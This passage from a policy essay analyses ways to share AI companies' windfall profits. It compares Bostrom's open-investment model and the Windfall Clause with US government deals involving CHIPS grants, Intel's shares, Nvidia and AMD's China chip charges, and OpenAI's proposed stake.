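Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book inspired the Windfall Clause, has since argued for a model much closer to the present system. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence and let people and governments around the world buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose special punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

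He argues that this would spread the gains more evenly than an American government project would. He measures evenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. It would be about 0.96 for a project that Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, owned equally and no one else owned any part of.

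This is a fair argument against calling a purely national project inclusive, but it makes open investment look better than it is. Someone with no savings gets nothing from the shares in either case, while the national project would give a poor American as much as a rich one. If a windfall payment shared 10% of the gains equally among everyone in the world and the rest followed share ownership, Bostrom's coefficient would improve from about 0.91 to 0.82.

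Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them. But someone would have to give those organisations the money, and governments have the least to spend in the countries where the most people need help. A Windfall Clause could fill this gap by providing free shares.

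The two ideas can conflict, however. If governments credibly promised never to seize AI companies or tax them punitively, as Bostrom wants, a board would lose one of its main reasons to sign a Windfall Clause. The best time to sign would be when governments make that promise, with the company accepting a windfall obligation in return for protection from expropriation.

Bostrom also wants political and business elites to own shares, because they would then defend the company against confiscation. Critics of state ownership fear this same incentive. A senator with a large personal stake in an AI company would have a reason to oppose expensive safety rules as well as confiscation.

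### Money without control

A Windfall Trust could pay everyone on Earth while a few executives still decided which AI systems to build and when to release them. Seger and colleagues note that the public might even want to restrict access to a dangerous system, which receiving a dividend would not let people do.

A government can control much of what a company does without owning it. Bostrom gives the example of American weapons makers. Private investors own them, but the government is their main customer, decides who may see their secrets and can order them to put its needs first. The government could regulate AI companies as closely while a separate distributor shared out their profits, and neither would require it to own shares in them.

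## Agreements between AI companies and governments

The US government has signed contracts with chipmakers that work much like a Windfall Clause. It has also taken shares in Intel and demanded part of what Nvidia and AMD earn from AI chips in China. OpenAI has offered it shares for a public fund. Unlike most distributors, a government can also subsidise, license or punish the company that owes it money. A company might therefore sign to gain favour or avoid harm, which would weaken the claim that contracts are based on consent.

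### A windfall clause for chip factories

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help companies build chip factories and related plants in the United States. The Commerce Department required companies that received more than $150 million in direct funding to share unexpectedly high returns with the government. NIST, the Commerce agency that runs the programme, said it would waive this rule only in exceptional circumstances. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *Semiconductors* (2025) that 27 of the 40 projects that had won awards by July 2025 had profit-sharing terms.

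A company owes nothing unless a project's returns exceed the company's own forecast by a large, agreed margin. The government then receives a percentage of the excess. GAO found that the profit level at which sharing begins ranged from about $3 million to $29.2 billion, with a median of $7.7 billion. The government's percentage ranged from about 2% to 31%, with a median of 22%. The department's 2023 funding notice limited total repayment to 75% of the grant.

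Suppose a plant has these median terms and received $825 million, the median award among the 27 projects. If the plant makes a profit of $9.7 billion, the company owes 22% of the $2 billion above the threshold, or $440 million. The amount owed reaches its cap of $619 million at a profit of about $10.5 billion. At a profit of $20 billion, the company would still owe $619 million, about 3% of the profit.

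The Windfall Clause works the other way round, with rates that rise as profits grow. The CHIPS terms are mainly meant to avoid overly large grants. The Commerce Department tried to make each grant just big enough to get the project built, so companies had a reason to understate their expected profits. The prospect of repayment gave them a reason to forecast honestly. The department generally doesn't expect to collect anything, because it set the repayment thresholds well above projected profits.

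These are nevertheless the easiest to defend of the government's contracts with chipmakers. Congress had authorised the grants, the department published the profit-sharing rule before companies applied, and a company that disliked the rule could turn down the money. Shareholders also gained, because a company would never have to repay more than three quarters of its grant. Directors could therefore justify the contract without arguing that goodwill was worth billions of dollars.

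A government could offer AI developers a similar trade, perhaps in return for cheap loans or public land for data centres. But it would need different terms to share a windfall. The CHIPS terms cover one project at a time, so a company could earn enormous profits elsewhere and owe nothing on them. Any money the government collects goes toward the purposes of the CHIPS Act.

### How Intel's grants became shares

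Intel signed a CHIPS grant agreement for up to $7.9 billion in November 2024. Nine months later, the Trump administration exchanged what remained of the grant for a stake in the company. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government would pay $8.9 billion: $5.7 billion left over from the grant and $3.2 billion for a separate programme to make secure chips for defence. In return, Intel would issue up to 433.3 million shares at an average price of $20.47.

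Intel described this as a 9.9% stake, based on the number of shares that existed beforehand. The stake is about 9% of the enlarged total, so an investor who had owned 10% of Intel would end up with about 9.1%. The government also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years.

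Notebookcheck reports that the deal removed the profit-sharing and repayment terms attached to the grants Intel had already received. The government did very well from the exchange. Under the 75% ceiling, it could have recovered at most $5.9 billion of Intel's original award. A filing by Intel (2026) shows that it sold new shares at $95 each in August 2026. At that price, the government's full 433.3 million shares would be worth about $41 billion.

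The cost to other shareholders depends on whether the $8.9 billion counts as payment for the government's shares. About three weeks after the deal, Nvidia agreed to buy Intel shares at $23.28 each, according to Intel (2025). At that price, the government's shares were worth about $10.1 billion. If the $8.9 billion was payment, the government got a discount of about $1.2 billion. If Intel would have received that money anyway, the other shareholders gave away $10.1 billion.

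In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Intel shareholder Paisner (2026) argues that the company got nothing meaningful for its shares, and quotes President Trump's boast that he paid zero for Intel. The complaint's own figures suggest that this is overstated. By June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion of its grant and earned another $850 million that the government had not yet paid. The remaining $4.8 billion or so still depended on reaching construction milestones, and the new deal released Intel from most of its obligations under the grant. That release had some value because Intel had lost $19 billion in 2024 and was slowing construction in Ohio.

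Paisner's account of how the deal came about is more troubling. On 7 August 2025 Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over alleged conflicts of interest. Tan visited the White House four days later, and the board approved the deal on 22 August. Trump later said that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion. The complaint alleges that the other directors feared similar attacks and couldn't judge the deal independently. If a court agreed, the directors could lose the protection of the business judgment rule.

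The government must also vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, with a few exceptions. This keeps officials from running the company, but it strengthens the directors who approved the deal. If every shareholder voted, opponents of the board would need about 55% of the shares the government doesn't own to win. Non-voting shares would have prevented officials from running the company without strengthening the directors.

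The government's legal authority is the weakest part of its deal with Intel. The CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees, and the administration interprets it as also allowing the government to take shares. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* points out that Congress has let only a few agencies hold equity, yet the administration has made about 30 equity deals. Intel warned investors that courts or a later government could find the transaction "unauthorized, void or voidable".

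Paisner wants a court to cancel the shares. He sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery in March 2026, and the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court the next month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

### A share of Nvidia's and AMD's sales in China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, sales that required export licences. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut* (2025) called the deal legally questionable. The White House press secretary said its legality was "still being ironed out", according to Tom's Hardware. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no rule requiring it, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia had not yet shipped any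 chips under the new licences.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25%. He imposed this charge as a tariff in January 2026. Under a new export rule, H200s going from Taiwan to China must first stop in the United States for testing, and the importer pays 25% of their value when they arrive there. The tariff exempts chips for most American uses.

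Unlike a Windfall Clause payment, this tariff doesn't depend on profit. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and costs $10,000 to make. If the seller can't raise the price, a $7,500 tariff cuts its profit from $20,000 to $12,500. If the chip costs $24,000 to make, the same tariff turns a $6,000 profit into a $1,500 loss, and the seller would do better not to export it. The tariff can also raise money much sooner. Nvidia would owe about $1.1 billion a year under the illustrative Windfall Clause, and the tariff would raise that much from $4.4 billion of chip sales.

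Nvidia's shareholders gain from paying for an export licence if the alternative is no licence, and lose if the company could have had one without paying. The right comparison depends on whether the government is allowed to sell export licences.

The government relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out three objections:

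- The tariff may not adjust imports in the sense Congress meant, since its apparent purpose is to collect money on chips bound for China.
- The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence.
- The Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The government's defenders can reply that the Supreme Court accepted licence fees under Section 232 in 1976, that the tariff might reach some chips for American use, and that a company could avoid it by making its chips in the United States. The Congressional Research Service doesn't predict who would win. Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the charge is plainly illegal, since the chips enter the country only because of a rule the government itself made. That seems the better view, because the company is paying for the same thing whether it pays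 the licensing office or customs.

But Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because if they won, the government could refuse the licences. Dong argues that many others could sue, including rival chipmakers, American customers who face longer waits, and states that collect less tax when Nvidia's profits fall. Two Nvidia shareholders did sue in January 2026, but they asked only to see company records.

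### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI's April 2026 proposal for a public wealth fund didn't specify where the first money would come from. Its later offer to the government suggests that OpenAI's own shares could provide it. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, the company proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its shares so that taxpayers wouldn't have to pay for the fund. OpenAI had discussed the idea with White House officials for more than a year.

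In June 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly in talks about taking a stake in OpenAI, but the two sides had not settled the details (Chen, 2026). In early July, reports said OpenAI could give the government a 5% stake, and that other leading AI companies would contribute too under the proposal (e.g., Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares in October, but it put them into a fund that it owns. By early December, OpenAI had not announced any transfer to the government.

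At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion, or $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of the stake's value every year, each person would get about $6 a year. The sum is small because it comes from one company at today's valuation. But ignoring tax and later dilution, the stake would bring in more than the illustrative Windfall Clause unless OpenAI's yearly profit exceeded about $1.5 trillion.

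Existing shareholders would bear the cost in proportion to their holdings. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity for the whole world, probably owns about 22% of the company. It would therefore bear more than $9 billion of a $43 billion gift to a fund for Americans.

OpenAI's board would also have to explain why the gift was reasonable. The company's status as a public benefit corporation would help, but protection from the Sanders bill would be a weak justification. If the bill has a 1% chance of taking half the company, avoiding it entirely is worth about 0.5% of the company, a tenth of a 5% gift. To break even, shareholders would have to expect other benefits, many of which the government could provide, such as federal contracts or lighter regulation.

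### Did the companies agree freely?

A good test of consent is to ask what a company would have had if it had refused, and whether it had a right to that.

| Agreement | What the company got or might get | What it risked by refusing | Effect on other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS profit-sharing | A grant | Losing a grant it had no right to | They gained overall |
| Intel's shares | Earlier payment and fewer conditions | Delays to its grant, and attacks on its chief executive | Dilution of about 9% |
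| Nvidia's and AMD's charge | Export licences | Losing sales in China | They gained compared with a ban |
| OpenAI's offer | Goodwill, and possibly favours | Unclear | Dilution of up to 5% |

The CHIPS terms pass this test easily, because a company that refused them was no worse off than before the programme existed, and nobody had promised it a subsidy.

Nvidia's case is less clear. The government can refuse a licence on national security grounds, so Nvidia had no right to sell the chips. But a 25% payment doesn't make a dangerous sale safe, and the government has no good reason to block a harmless one. When a regulator sells permission, the payment is very weak evidence that the company wanted to share its profits.

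Intel's deal comes closest to being involuntary. The company had a contractual right to at least the $850 million it had already earned, and administration officials had reportedly signalled that they might withhold promised grants. If Paisner's allegations are true, Intel gave up shares partly to get money the government already owed it and partly to protect its chief executive. Its board voted for the deal, but a vote under such pressure is poor evidence of consent.

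O'Keefe and colleagues expect fear of taxes and expropriation to persuade some firms to sign the Windfall Clause. A company that signs to make a tax less likely can still be acting voluntarily, because Congress is entitled to tax AI companies. The pressure becomes improper when an official threatens harm that the law doesn't allow, or uses a power that Congress granted for another purpose. An independent distributor has no licences or grants to withhold, so it can't apply this pressure itself, but a government could apply it on the distributor's behalf.

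A company may also be too willing to share its profits. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that the offer raises questions about conflicts of interest in regulation. If OpenAI got weaker safety rules in return for the stake, neither side would have reason to challenge the bargain in court. Most challenges would come from shareholders and competitors, who sue to protect their own money.

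### What a statute could add to a contract

Congress could begin by stating which agency may hold AI shares, how it must vote them and when it may sell them. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Congress was considering letting the president take stakes in companies by amending the Defense Production Act, a law that helps the government secure supplies for national defence. The report supports government shareholding in some industries but calls for clear rules against political favouritism. An AI fund would need such rules even more, because it would hold shares for decades under many presidents.

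Regular payments to the public also require a statute, because the president can agree to accept shares but only Congress can authorise spending the dividends. Congress could also forbid officials to waive a company's debt or change the terms without congressional approval.

Another useful rule would settle what happens if Congress later taxes the same profits. Suppose a company owes a global distributor $100 billion under its contract and owes $250 billion under a new tax.

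| Rule | Distributor receives | Government receives | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both apply in full | $100 billion | $250 billion | $350 billion |
| The company subtracts its contract payment from the tax | $100 billion | $150 billion | $250 billion |
| The tax cancels the contract payment | $0 | $250 billion | $250 billion |

The company pays the same under the last two rules, so it has little reason to care which one Congress chooses. The choice matters a great deal to people in other countries, because the last rule gives them nothing. A contract that ended whenever a government introduced a tax would therefore let one country take money promised to the world. It would be better for the contract to end only if the new tax also paid people abroad, or for Congress to let companies subtract what they had paid the distributor.

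State legislatures could protect directors who sign these clauses. Delaware, for example, could declare that a board doesn't breach its duties by signing a clause that meets certain conditions, such as published terms, an independent distributor and a limit on the percentage of profits. In 2024, within months of the lower court's decision against the Moelis agreement, Delaware's legislature expressly allowed companies to make similar agreements with shareholders. A law protecting directors would let a board sign even when a windfall was no longer remote. It would also remove some of the shareholders' protection, so it would be sensible to require a shareholder vote for large promises.

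### What a contract could add to a statute

A contract can reach foreign companies and beneficiaries, and it can also outlast a statute. If Congress passed an AI tax and repealed it ten years later, a company that had also signed a contract with an independent distributor would still owe the distributor.

Contracts can also bind the government, though less firmly. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded investors to take over failing savings banks by promising favourable accounting rules. Congress withdrew the rules in 1989, and the Supreme Court held in 1996 that the government was liable for breaking its contracts. An AI company might similarly agree to share its windfall if the government promised not to single it out for a punitive tax. A later Congress could still impose the tax, but the company might be able to claim damages.

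Such a promise would need very clear wording and the approval of Congress. An agency's signature alone may give a company little protection. The Commerce Department can change its agreement with Intel by itself to comply with future federal law, and no other part of the government has promised to support the deal. Intel also warned that enforcing a contract against the government is "inherently uncertain".

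The best way to combine contract and law would be for Congress to decide in advance what to offer AI companies and what share of a windfall to ask for in return. The government has moved partly in this direction with chip research. The Commerce Department warned applicants for new funding that it might expect shares in their projects (Covington, 2025). Applicants could then decide whether the money was worth giving up those shares, which Intel couldn't do when it signed its original grant agreement.

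A company that needed nothing from the government could still refuse to sign a contract. Congress could deal with this by passing a windfall tax and exempting companies that had signed an approved contract on equally demanding terms. Companies would pay about the same either way, but those with contracts could send the money to a global distributor. But this arrangement needs as many votes in Congress as a tax does, and some legislators who would support a tax might not want to let the money leave the country.
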